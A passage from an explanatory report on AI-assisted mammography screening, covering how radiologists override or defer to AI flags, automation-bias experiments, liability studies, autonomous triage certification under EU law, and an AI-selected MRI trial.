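| Recalls per 1,000 | 105 | 111 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| PPV of recall | 4.4% | 5.0% |

Cancer detection rose by 21.6%, with similar increases among Black, Hispanic and white women and among women with dense breasts. If detection and recall rates had not changed, the radiologists would have found about 207 fewer cancers in the second period and recalled about 1,250 fewer women. They therefore recalled about five more women without cancer for each extra cancer they found.

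The specialists reviewed 16,763 scans, or 8.0% of the total. Each was an override, because the first radiologist had seen the AI's assessment and still passed the scan. The radiologists recalled 23,278 women in all. Even if the AI had flagged all of them, the radiologists would have overridden 42% of its flags.

### How many decisions the review changed

Louis and colleagues do not report how many of the 16,763 reviews led to a recall, or how many of the extra cancers came from the reviews. They write that they could not separate the effect of the review from the effect of showing the AI's marks to the first radiologist. If all the extra recalls had come from the review, about 7% of the reviewed scans would have led to a recall.

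An earlier trial of the review at a single practice gives firmer numbers. Kim, Holt and colleagues (2024), in *AI Driven Safeguard Review Process Helps Detect Aggressive Breast Cancers*, report on 40,532 examinations between July 2021 and June 2022:

| Step | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Passed by the first radiologist and flagged by the AI | 2,296 |
| Judged a possible miss by the reviewing specialist | 130 |
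| Cancer found | 41 |

The specialist agreed with the first radiologist in 94% of the reviews, close to the 96% of flags that the Aberdeen reviewers dismissed. The other 6% led to the detection of 41 cancers beyond the 219 that the practice found without the review, an increase of 19%. The increase in ASSURE was only slightly larger, which suggests that the second review may account for much of it, though the practice used a different version of the AI.

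The American reviews found about 18 cancers per 1,000 flags, more than twice the rate in Aberdeen. A higher rate is to be expected, since two people had already read each scan in Aberdeen. Kim and colleagues classed nine of the 41 cancers as aggressive, about the same share as among the cancers found without the review.

### The company's role and the before-and-after design

DeepHealth is a subsidiary of RadNet, an outpatient imaging company, and MedTech Spectrum's *Scaling AI in Mammography* describes the 109 sites as RadNet's own deployment. So the same corporate group sold the software, ran the screening and published the results. Seven of the nine people who wrote the ASSURE paper were DeepHealth employees or shareholders, and the other two were paid consultants. The company does not share the data. In Aberdeen and Germany, by contrast, university researchers carried out the main analysis.

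ASSURE also had no control group screened at the same time, so other changes between the two periods could explain part of the gain. The gain remained after adjusting for age, race, breast density and the radiologist, but its size was uncertain, with a range of 0.35 to 2.23 extra cancers per 1,000. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* cautions that the larger and more precise gains from AI come from non-randomized studies, a pattern that hidden differences between groups would produce.

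PaidTrials' *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence* describes a stronger design. A computer will randomly assign each examination to be read with or without the AI, so the researchers can compare each radiologist's readings under both conditions and see how they change with practice. The deadline for taking part is March 2030.

### Final decision or second look

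Nobody has compared the two arrangements directly, but both studies suggest that the value of a second look depends on who makes the first decision. In Korea, reviewing the specialists' dismissals would have required rereading at least 422 scans and apparently would have found none of the cancers known so far. Reviewing the general radiologists' dismissals could have found up to ten cancers.

The American results fit this pattern. *Multistage AI-Driven Workflow Improves General Radiologist Screening Mammography Performance* (McCabe, Louis and colleagues, 2025) splits nearly the same set of examinations by the first radiologist's training. After adjustment, detection by the 60 general radiologists rose from 3.76 to 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations. Detection by the 35 radiologists with specialist training in breast imaging rose from 4.47 to 4.76, which could be due to chance. General radiologists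 read about 70% of American screening mammograms, according to DeepHealth's announcement of the full paper (Axente, 2026, *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients*).

The general radiologists' recall rate also rose, from 9.1% to 10.4%, or about 11 more recalls for each extra cancer found. In the single-practice trial, specialists reviewed 56 scans for each cancer found. Louis and colleagues write that the review gives nearly the full benefit of double reading for less than a tenth of the added effort. That is plausible if effort is measured in scans, but the reviews take time from breast specialists, who are in short supply. Hall (2026), in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists*, reports that an editorial on the McCabe study also raised concerns about the review's efficiency.

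A second review may also change the first decision. McCabe and colleagues suggested that radiologists' awareness of the review could have affected recall rates. A radiologist who knows that a respected colleague will check every dismissed flag may recall a doubtful case to avoid having to discuss it, or may dismiss it more readily because someone else will look. The extra recalls would add false alarms that don't appear in the count of reviews. If radiologists instead dismissed more cases, the review would look more productive than it is, because it would be catching cancers they would otherwise have recalled themselves.

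### Cancers that have not yet come to light

Neither study has followed women long enough to count the cancers among those whose AI flags were dismissed. Chang and colleagues plan to link their data to South Korea's national cancer registry and publish the results after 2026. The registry should show how many cancers appeared among the women whose AI flags the specialists dismissed, and among the roughly 250 whose recalls they withdrew.

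American women often return for screening after a year, so many of those in ASSURE should have had another mammogram by the end of 2023. Yet Hall reported in July 2026 that the researchers still lacked data on interval cancers and missed cancers. When they have it, they should separate the scans that the specialist also passed from those where the specialist wanted a recall and the first radiologist refused. Cancers in the second group would show the harm of letting the first radiologist overrule the specialist who reviews their decision.

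## Experiments in which the AI advice was sometimes wrong

Live screening programs show how often clinicians reject an AI's advice, but they provide much less evidence about how often clinicians follow it when it is wrong. Programs can't deliberately insert false advice into real women's results. When the AI and a radiologist both miss a cancer, the records can't show whether the missing flag misled the radiologist.

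In an experiment, researchers can pick mammograms with known outcomes, choose where the AI's advice is wrong, and have the same people read them with and without it. But the readers know that no patient's care depends on their answers, and the test sets contain far more cancers and AI errors than real screening does.

### False ratings from a pretend AI

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale from normal to highly suspicious. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

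| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists in all three experience groups overrode correct suggestions about one time in five. Experience mattered much more for the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions. Very experienced radiologists found the right category for five or six of them, and inexperienced ones for two or three.

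Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. They gave the AI's accuracy a median score of nine out of ten and their own rating skills two, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*.

These figures probably exaggerate how often an AI would mislead radiologists in a clinic. Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than real systems make, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated wrongly on their own. A wrong BI-RADS category also does not always change the decision to recall a woman. This early experiment shows that a trusted AI can mislead even very experienced radiologists, but it does not establish how often that would happen in screening.

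A later experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include readings without AI. Nine readers each assessed 20 scans with and without AI marks. Where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans as unremarkable without the marks but only 23% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each group made only 30 such readings in each condition, but the pattern matches the one in mammography.

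### Cancers the AI did not mark

An AI can also mislead readers by leaving a cancer unmarked. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested this on ten readers from the British screening program, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with Lunit's software, which marked any area scoring at least 10 out of 100. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 mammograms with false marks.

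| Median reader | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Caught cancers that the AI had missed | 71% | 39% |
| Cleared healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged | 21% | 39% |

Of the 14 cancers the AI missed, the median reader caught about ten alone but only five or six with the AI. On the mammograms with false marks, readers did better with the AI than without it.

Readers may have taken the AI's low scores as reassurance, which could explain this second result. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI made three false marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly wanted a recall when they read it without the AI, and two did when they could see the marks.

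Cameras tracked where the readers looked. When the AI had missed a cancer, they paused on 0.44 points per second, compared with 0.47 without AI. That 6% drop seems too small to explain why they missed so many more cancers, so they probably also saw some of the cancers but dismissed them because the AI hadn't marked them. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a radiologist who worries about a lesion's faintly spiky edge but drops the concern because the AI scored the lesion low.

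The readers always used the AI in the second round, when they caught fewer cancers and cleared more healthy women. Both changes would also have occurred if the readers had simply become less willing to recall women by then. The eye-tracking data in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) are some evidence against this explanation, because the readers' gaze changed only when the AI was wrong.

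Another eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, observed 12 breast radiologists. With AI, they were more accurate and spent more of their time looking at suspicious areas and less elsewhere. This helps when the AI has marked the cancer, but it means an unmarked cancer gets less attention.

An AI could cause readers to overlook many of the cancers it misses and still help them find more cancers overall. The AI missed 35% of the cancers in Taib and colleagues' test set. In the Korean study, an AI from the same company, with the same threshold, missed about 14% of the known cancers. If readers' detection of that 14% fell by 32 percentage points, they would overlook about an additional 4% of a program's cancers. The Korean specialists found 14% more cancers with the AI than without it.

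### The Swedish study of 758 examinations

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* tested double reading and consensus together. Three radiologists shared the reading of 758 mammograms from Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm. Half the women were diagnosed with cancer within two years. Six weeks later, the radiologists read the same mammograms again with Lunit's scores and marks. They had no earlier mammograms for comparison.

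| | Cancers caught (of 379) | Healthy women cleared (of 379) |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening, without AI | 232 (61%) | 373 (98%) |
| Study radiologists without AI | 307 (81%) | 255 (67%) |
| Study radiologists with AI | 284 (75%) | 326 (86%) |
| AI alone | 261 (69%) | 364 (96%) |

With the AI, the radiologists missed 39 cancers that they had caught without it and caught 16 that they had missed without it, so they caught 23 fewer overall. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women.

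Across the two reading positions, individual radiologists withdrew 168 flags and added six. Of the withdrawn flags, 57 were on women with cancer, as were five of the six new ones. Most of the 16 newly detected cancers must therefore have come from consensus discussions that reached a different decision the second time. Nobody read the mammograms twice without AI, so it is unclear how many decisions would have changed anyway, but chance would not produce such an uneven split between withdrawn and added flags.

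The radiologists were much more likely to withdraw a flag when they had found the scan less suspicious. For scans they had rated 3 out of 5 for suspicion, they withdrew 30% of their flags in one reading position and 48% in the other. They withdrew almost none for scans they had rated 5.

The artificially high cancer rate affected these results. The radiologists seem to have noticed that cancer was common and flagged scans much more freely than they would in a clinic. Without AI, they recalled a third of the healthy women, which no screening program does. In real screening, they would have far fewer doubtful flags to withdraw.

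The high cancer rate also made it more dangerous to trust the AI when it rated a scan normal. The AI did not flag 482 of the 758 scans, and 118 of those women (24%) had cancer. In ordinary screening, where six in every 1,000 women have cancer, only about one in 500 unflagged women would have it if the AI were equally accurate. Dismissing a doubtful finding because the AI had not flagged it was therefore often a mistake in this test, though it would usually be sensible in a clinic.

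The study is therefore good evidence that an AI's threshold can change how readily radiologists recall women, but poor evidence that AI support reduces the number of cancers found in practice. MASAI, a much larger randomised trial, found that AI support increased that number.

### Correcting an AI and correcting a colleague

An experiment in Strasbourg, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, compared how radiologists treat mistakes by an AI and by a colleague. Four second readers assessed mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. They could see the first reader's marks and accept or change them. The researchers randomly chose whether the first reader was an AI or a radiologist, and whether to tell the second reader which it was.

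When the first reader was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if the first reader was an AI. Second readers corrected the AI in 19.1% of readings when told they were checking an AI, and in 13.6% when not told.

This extra skepticism may have led the second readers to dismiss some correct flags. All 13 of the correct flags they dismissed came from the AI, though in six of those cases the readers did not know the AI had made the flag. The cancers were small, with a median size of 11 mm, and some of the AI's boxes may have been too large or too small to draw attention to them.

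The Strasbourg readers were much more willing to correct the AI than the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that the Strasbourg readers had a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes beforehand, whereas Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists had just seen the AI get ten cases right in a row.

Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert.

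### A simulation of readers who follow or resist the AI

The effect of following an AI also depends on its role in the screening program. Researchers in Australia simulated this with 149,105 past screening examinations from the state of Victoria. Their AI alone caught 75.0% of cancers, compared with 66.3% for the average radiologist and 79.8% for the existing program, in which two radiologists read each examination and a third settles disagreements.

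The researchers first assumed that the AI did not influence anyone's judgement. They then had the simulated readers switch to the AI's opinion in up to half the cases where they disagreed with it. In one version, readers switched only when the AI was right, in another only when it was wrong, and in a third regardless.

| Share of cancers caught | No influence | Readers switch only when the AI is right | Readers switch only when the AI is wrong |
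|---|---|---|---|
| One reader, with the AI as an aid | About 66% | 74.6% | About 63% |
| AI decides whether one or two people read | 77.2% | About 83% | About 73% |
| AI replaces one of two readers | 82.3% | Little change | Below 79.8% |

Triage depended the most on how readers used the AI. It did worse than the existing program if readers ignored the AI's opinion, and matched the program if they used the AI to correct their own reading in 15% of the disagreements in which the AI was right.

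Replacing a reader with the AI was the safest of the three arrangements because only the third reader saw the AI's assessment. That reader would have to give in to the AI in roughly 30% of disagreements before the program caught fewer cancers than it does now.

When readers changed their decisions to match the AI's, whether or not it was right, a single reader improved because the AI was more accurate than the average radiologist. But a program with double reading got worse as its decisions moved closer to those of the AI alone, which caught fewer cancers than the program did.

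The simulation generously assumes that the third reader recalls 97.5% of women with cancer who reach that stage, a rate taken from past cases. The London pairs kept only about a quarter of the AI-flagged cancers that the clinics had missed. If Australian third readers behaved similarly, replacing a reader would find fewer extra cancers than the simulation suggests.

The amount of influence was also an assumption. Real readers, like the Swedish radiologists, are more likely to defer to the AI on a faint shadow than on an obvious tumor, but the simulation did not include this difference.

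### What jurors think of a radiologist who overruled the AI

Radiologists may also have a legal reason to follow AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. They read about radiologists sued by patients for missing something on a scan, in one case bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

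| What jurors learned about the AI | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Just over 56% |
| It had also missed the bleed | 50% |
| It had also missed the bleed, and how often its normal results were wrong | About 33% |
| It had found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but jurors were much harsher when the AI had found the bleed. They were more sympathetic to the radiologist when they learned how often the AI made mistakes.

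The same team's second experiment, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, tested whether the timing of the radiologist's reading mattered. The 282 participants read about a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI flag. If the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. This fell to 53% if the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result.

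These results give radiologists a reason to accept flags they do not believe. A radiologist who dismisses a flag that turns out to be cancer could face a lawsuit in which the AI's result is evidence against them. Accepting a false flag leads to an unnecessary recall for the woman but carries little legal risk for the radiologist. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that the cost of disagreeing with AI is "too high", and that patients then face extra tests and anxiety.

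A lawsuit also misleads jurors about how reliable the AI's flags are, because it concerns a flag that was right. In London, 96% of the flags that the pairs dismissed were on women without cancer. Error rates give jurors that context, which may be why they changed jurors' minds.

It is less clear whether fear of lawsuits changes what radiologists do. The jurors read short descriptions of brain and chest scans, without lawyers, witnesses or courtroom deliberation. Sánchez calls the idea that AI will lead to more defensive testing an untested hypothesis. American radiologists in the ASSURE study still dismissed at least 42% of AI flags, though a specialist then reviewed those decisions.

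Sánchez cites an opinion article reporting that the body handling negligence claims against England's health service has already received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

### Which readers override well

Experience helped radiologists resist the AI's false flags in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment and in the brain-scan experiment. This fits the Korean results, in which breast specialists used the AI better than general radiologists. Experience seems to help less when the AI fails to mark a cancer. Taib and colleagues' readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed many more of those cancers with the AI than without it. In an editorial that Hall describes, the radiologist Paola Clauser makes the same distinction.

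Radiologists also defer to the AI more when they are less confident, either in general or about a particular scan. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the least experienced radiologists had little faith in their own ratings and followed the AI the most. The Swedish radiologists mostly gave up findings that they had been unsure about from the start. Deferring when unsure is reasonable if unsure readers are more often wrong, but readers are most likely to be unsure about early cancers.

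Readers can respond to the AI very differently even when they see the same scans. In the Swedish study, the radiologist who did all the second readings withdrew 41% of their flags after seeing the AI's results, compared with 21% for the two who shared the first readings. The second reader's withdrawals were also correct slightly more often (69% against 62%), so withdrawing more flags did not mean taking less care. The paper is inconsistent about whether this radiologist was more or less experienced than the others.

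Training alone may not prevent wrong AI advice from misleading doctors. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a chatbot gave them wrong advice. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have reduced the problem without removing it.

Feedback about which overrides were right might help more, but none of these experiments compared readers with and without it. The ten opening cases in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment suggest that a short run of good results can build too much trust. Clauser recommends regularly testing the AI on a local set of mammograms, because radiologists who are used to it working well may not notice if it gets worse after a software update.

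Many radiologists think it is safer to read a scan before seeing the AI's result. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane calls this the easiest protection against being swayed, and also advises radiologists to write a line each time they and the AI disagree. The second juror experiment suggests that reading first might also protect them legally. But none of the mammography experiments here compared reading first with seeing the AI's result immediately. According to RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, researchers are now studying when to show the result.

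### Where laboratory and live results disagree

Readers in several of the experiments followed the AI too easily, while clinicians in live programs dismiss most AI flags, including some correct ones. Much of this difference comes from how often the flags are right. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the AI gave correct advice for 38 of the 50 mammograms. In Stockholm, only about one in 100 flags raised by the AI alone led to a cancer diagnosis, so clinicians had good reason to expect any such flag to be false.

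The results for cancers that the AI does not flag are harder to reconcile. Taib and colleagues' readers caught 45% fewer of these cancers with the AI than without it. If the Korean specialists had reacted the same way, they would have lost about five of the 12 cancers that they found and the AI missed, but they appear to have lost none.

The Korean specialists had to record a decision before seeing the AI's result, which may have made them more willing to stand by that decision. They also knew that their second decision would affect a real patient. But the zero could be misleading, because women whose recalls they withdrew would normally have had no further tests.

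The German results are closer to the laboratory ones. Radiologists found about 44% fewer cancers than expected among scans the AI had tagged normal, though their choice of software may explain the difference.

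## Acting on the AI without a radiologist's veto: automatic clearance and AI-selected MRI

In every live program described so far, a clinician could overrule the AI before a woman received her result. Two newer arrangements remove that step. Software from Vara, the Berlin company that developed the German warnings, can now clear the least suspicious scans without a radiologist looking at them. In a Stockholm trial, women with high AI scores were offered an MRI even though radiologists had judged their mammograms normal.

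### A certificate for clearing scans automatically

In September 2026, Vara obtained a CE certificate for what it calls autonomous triage. A company needs a CE certificate to sell this kind of medical device in the European Union. Vara's AI reports the scans it classes as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. According to Vara, no other AI is certified to report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it.

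The certificate covers organised screening programs but not patients with symptoms, as The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* explains. A program would therefore need another way to alert a clinician when a woman mentions a lump at her screening appointment. In the MASAI trial, symptoms accounted for about a quarter of recalls among women with scores below 10.

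A threshold decides which scans count as clearly normal, and it can differ from site to site. Vara's monitoring system, ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring), sets it and then tracks several signals:

- changes in the mammography equipment
- whether the software is working properly
- daily performance figures
- the site's recall and cancer detection rates

If these signals move outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. Vara's post does not give the limits, the share of scans the AI may clear, or how much control a program has over the threshold.

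Almost everything known about ATMON comes from its maker, Vara. An independent certification body assessed the product, but The Next Web reports that Vara has not named that body. MedTech Dive and AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage* mostly repeat the company's description. Vara says it has tracked every case in clinical use since 2019. That experience is useful, but it comes from a product used on scans that radiologists also read.

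The certificate lets Vara sell the automatic mode, but national guidelines determine whether a program may use it. England's guidance, for example, requires double reading. Vara wrote that programs would not adopt the mode "tomorrow", and none of the reports on the certification names a program that uses it.

### What the missing radiologists would have caught

The main evidence comes from a simulation in PRAIM, the German study in which Vara's software tagged some scans as normal but radiologists still read them. Eisemann and colleagues recalculated the results as if nobody had read the tagged scans, which made up 56.7% of the total. They left out every recall and every cancer detected from those scans in the AI group.

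| AI group compared with control group | Radiologists read every scan | AI clears the tagged scans |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | +17.6% | +16.7% |
| Cases sent to a consensus meeting | +1.4% | −19.4% |
| Recalls | −2.5% | −15.0% |
| Biopsies | +8.2% | +5.8% |

The 16.7% gain in cancers found comes from the rest of the AI arrangement, mainly the warnings on high-scoring scans, and is as uncertain as the original 17.6%. Clearing scans unread can only reduce the number of cancers found, unless radiologists use the time they save to read other scans better. The useful comparison is between the two columns, which show that without the human check, the program would have missed very few additional cancers and avoided many recalls.

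The raw counts, scaled in this table to a million women, show more clearly what the check achieved. The table combines the AI and control groups because some radiologists switched software when a scan looked suspicious.

| Per million women screened | All scans | From scans tagged normal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed at a consensus meeting | 117,700 | 29,200 | 25% |
| Recalled | 41,900 | 6,600 | 16% |
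| Biopsied | 10,400 | 360 | 3.5% |
| Cancer found | 6,240 | 97 | 1.6% |

Radiologists therefore recalled 68 women for each cancer they found on a tagged scan. Each reading took a mean of 39 seconds, so reading every tagged scan twice comes to about 125 hours for each cancer found. In Aberdeen, each extra cancer found by reviewing AI flags took two to three hours of senior readers' time. A program short of radiologists could probably find more cancers by moving some of their time from the lowest-scoring scans to the highest-scoring ones.

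Automatic clearance would cut readings by 56.7% but, at the reading speeds measured, would save only about 45% of reading time, because tagged scans are quicker to read than untagged ones, which took a mean of 67 seconds. It would also save the time for the consensus meetings it avoids.

The simulation also assumes that two radiologists still read all the other scans, although Vara's certificate requires only one. In Norway, one of the two readers had scored 23% of the cancers found at screening as normal, so a program that also dropped the second reader for the remaining scans could lose far more than 1.6% of its cancers. PRAIM provides no evidence for that arrangement.

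Radiologists might also read the remaining scans differently, because cancer would be more than twice as common in those scans, at about 14 per 1,000 instead of 6. In the Swedish laboratory study of 758 examinations, radiologists who saw many cancers flagged scans much more readily. If the same happened in a real program, radiologists could find more cancers, but recalls might fall by less.

The number of cancers missed through automatic clearance depends heavily on the threshold. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* describes an earlier estimate of what share of screen-detected cancers a program would miss if nobody read the scans with the lowest AI scores. It would miss none if it left 60% of scans unread, 0.3% at 70% and 2.6% at 80%. A company or program that sought a slightly larger cut in workload could therefore miss many more cancers.

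### What monitoring can and cannot detect

ATMON should be good at detecting a sudden change in the AI's scores. With automatic clearance, a shift toward higher scores, like the one in London, would be fairly safe because more scans would go to radiologists, but a shift toward lower scores would be dangerous because the AI would clear more scans, including some with cancer. A large shift of either kind would show up within days or weeks in the share of scans that the AI clears each day.

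A gradual rise in missed cancers is much harder to notice. A typical PRAIM site screened about 40,000 women during the study and found about 250 cancers. At the rate in the table, automatic clearance would have missed about four of them. If the number missed doubled to eight, the site's detection rate would fall by less than 2%, while chance alone could easily move it by 10% in either direction.

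A program could ask radiologists to read a random sample of the cleared scans. But in PRAIM, radiologists found only one cancer per 5,800 scans the AI had tagged as normal. At that rate, they would have to read nearly 60,000 scans to find ten cancers. The best evidence would be the number of interval cancers in women whose scans the AI had cleared, but this takes two years to collect in Germany, and the AI could clear hundreds of thousands more scans in that time.

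### Human oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output in a particular situation, and stop the system. The Act does not require a person to check every result.

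The Act treats AI in medical devices such as Vara's as high-risk, but the EU has postponed the duties for this group. The Next Web reports that Article 14, which requires human oversight, will apply from 2 August 2028. Vara's post says the Act already requires this oversight, and MedTech Dive reports that the company believes ATMON helped it meet the requirement. But Vara got its certificate under a different law, the Medical Device Regulation, so the certificate does not show that the product complies with Article 14.

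Vara argues that the law requires a human "on the loop", meaning someone who supervises the system as a whole, and that ATMON provides this. The argument is strong on detecting malfunctions and stopping the automatic mode, because ATMON monitors for malfunctions and can stop that mode. It is weaker on reversing a particular result, because nobody looks at a cleared scan and so nobody has a reason to disagree with it. Article 14 is also about what people can do, and ATMON is software. Even if it can return a site to full reading by itself, which would be a useful safeguard, compliance may depend on who receives its alerts, what they can see and whether they can open a cleared scan.

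The word "proportionate" helps Vara's case because PRAIM suggests that a human check of every low-scoring scan finds few cancers and causes many false alarms. A regulator could reasonably accept supervision of the whole system instead. This is a prediction, since no regulator has yet had to enforce Article 14 against such a product.

### Reasons for caution

The Next Web makes the most direct criticism of the certification, pointing out that PRAIM tested radiologists working with AI, not AI clearing scans alone. The simulation partly addresses this, but it used decisions by radiologists who knew they were responsible for every scan.

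Eisemann and colleagues, who include Vara employees, did not treat the simulation as sufficient either. They wrote that guidelines, for example, should define when AI may replace human double reading, and that the risks, benefits and legal consequences should be evaluated before it does.

Copenhagen's screening program simulated automatic decisions but still chose to have a radiologist read every scan. The Korean study's researchers also wanted radiologists to keep the final decision.

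These are reasons to test automatic clearance in a randomised trial before using it widely. They are weaker reasons to keep having two radiologists read every low-scoring scan forever, because that also causes false alarms and takes radiologists' time.

### An MRI scan for women the radiologists had cleared

When an AI rates a scan as suspicious and radiologists do not, a program can offer the woman a better test. ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, did this with MRI. The Lancet published the main results on 30 November 2026.

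Women first had ordinary screening with double reading. An AI called AISmartDensity also scored the mammograms, and the trial invited women with very high scores whom the radiologists had not recalled. Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, describe how the score combines three estimates:

- the woman's risk of developing breast cancer in the next five years
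- how easily her breast tissue could hide a tumor
- how strongly the images suggest that she has cancer now

Gudmundsson (2026) reports in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* that the AI rated 4,555 of 59,810 women with normal mammograms (7.6%) as high-risk. Of these, 1,315 took part. Each woman was randomly assigned either to be offered an MRI scan or to continue with ordinary screening.

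The researchers followed the women for 27 months and counted delayed detection, which they defined as an interval cancer, an invasive tumor larger than 15 mm or a cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. Hall gives the rates as 4.8 per 1,000 women offered MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 in the comparison group. Each group had about 650 women, so these rates correspond to roughly three women and 17 women. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of the effect is uncertain. A 95% confidence interval calculated from those rough counts runs from a 40% to a 95% reduction.

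Most of the difference came from interval cancers, which fell by 19.4 per 1,000. In DENSE, an earlier Dutch trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts, they fell by 4.1 per 1,000. The trials differed in country and MRI schedule, but such a large gap suggests that the AI was better than breast density at identifying women who needed another test.

Women the AI had rated low-risk had a delayed-detection rate of just under 3 per 1,000. They were not part of the randomized comparison, but the contrast with 26 per 1,000 shows that the score distinguished higher-risk from lower-risk women well, even among those radiologists had already cleared.

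### Why a better test changes the disagreement

In Aberdeen, senior readers settled the same kind of disagreement by looking at the mammogram again, and found about 8 cancers per 1,000 flagged women. In Stockholm, MRI found 64 cancers per 1,000 women scanned. The groups are not directly comparable, because the Stockholm AI selected a smaller share of women and those women had volunteered for a trial. Even so, the eightfold difference suggests that a second look at a mammogram misses many cancers.

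A second look at a mammogram can only help if the cancer is visible on it. Of the 36 women in whom MRI detected cancer, 16 had a higher AI score for hidden tumors or future risk than for signs of cancer. Their scores mainly indicated that a normal mammogram was not very reassuring, and a radiologist could agree and still be right that the images showed nothing suspicious.

The radiologists' decision not to recall a woman stood, but they could not block the offer of an MRI scan, so nobody had to decide whether to believe them or the AI. Radiologists then read the MRI scan, which gave them better images, and decided whether she needed further tests.

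Some of the cancers might have been visible on the mammograms. Salim and colleagues noticed subtle signs on some of them in hindsight and planned a study in which radiologists would reread the mammograms of everyone in the trial. If the radiologists recall most of the women with cancer and few others, a program without enough MRI scanners could get much of the benefit from a careful second reading. If they dismiss most of the women with cancer, as the London pairs did with early cancers, the benefit depends on MRI.

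### False alarms and scanner time

The interim paper follows the women whom the trial assigned to MRI:

| Step | Women |
|---|---|
| Offered MRI | 663 |
| Had the scan | 559 |
| Radiologists saw a possible cancer | 95 |
| Had a biopsy | 71 |
| Cancer found | 36 |

Of the 95 women with a suspicious MRI scan, 38% were diagnosed with cancer, a higher rate than among women recalled in most mammography programs. But 59 of the 559 women scanned (11%) had a suspicious result without a confirmed cancer, several times the false-alarm rate of an ordinary screen. Thirty-five of them had a biopsy that found no cancer. The other 24 had no biopsy, usually because the spot did not show on ultrasound, and were due to have up to three more MRI scans over two years. A few of these 24 may turn out to have cancer.

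These counts and the final results imply that the hospital carried out about 40 scans and raised about four false alarms for each delayed diagnosis that the offer of MRI prevented. At 12 minutes per scan, that is about eight hours of scanning, not counting preparation, the injection of contrast dye or the radiologists' time.

Strand (2026), in *Forskningsrapport*, reports that AI-selected MRI finds one cancer for every 15 women scanned, compared with one in 60 when breast density decides who gets MRI. Salim and colleagues estimate that the cost per cancer found would be similar to that of ordinary mammography, assuming an MRI scan costs ten times as much as a mammogram. Their estimate covers only the scans. The yield should fall after the first round, because the first MRI finds cancers that have built up over several years.

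MRI found 36 cancers but prevented only about 14 delayed diagnoses. Some of the other 22 would probably have been found at the next mammogram while still small, and some might never have caused harm. Overdiagnosis is probably a smaller problem here than with the extra cancers in PRAIM, because only five of the 35 tumors that surgeons had removed were purely in situ. Comparing all the cancers in the two groups over several screening rounds would give a better estimate.

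The definition of delayed detection probably also favors MRI. About a quarter of the tumors that surgeons removed after MRI measured 17 mm or more, and three had spread to the lymph nodes. The final rate implies only about three delayed detections in the whole MRI group, so the researchers seem not to have counted most of the large cancers that MRI found. This is defensible, since those women may have been diagnosed up to two years earlier than they would have been without MRI. But the fivefold reduction then describes when cancers were found, and does not show that five times fewer women had a large tumor.

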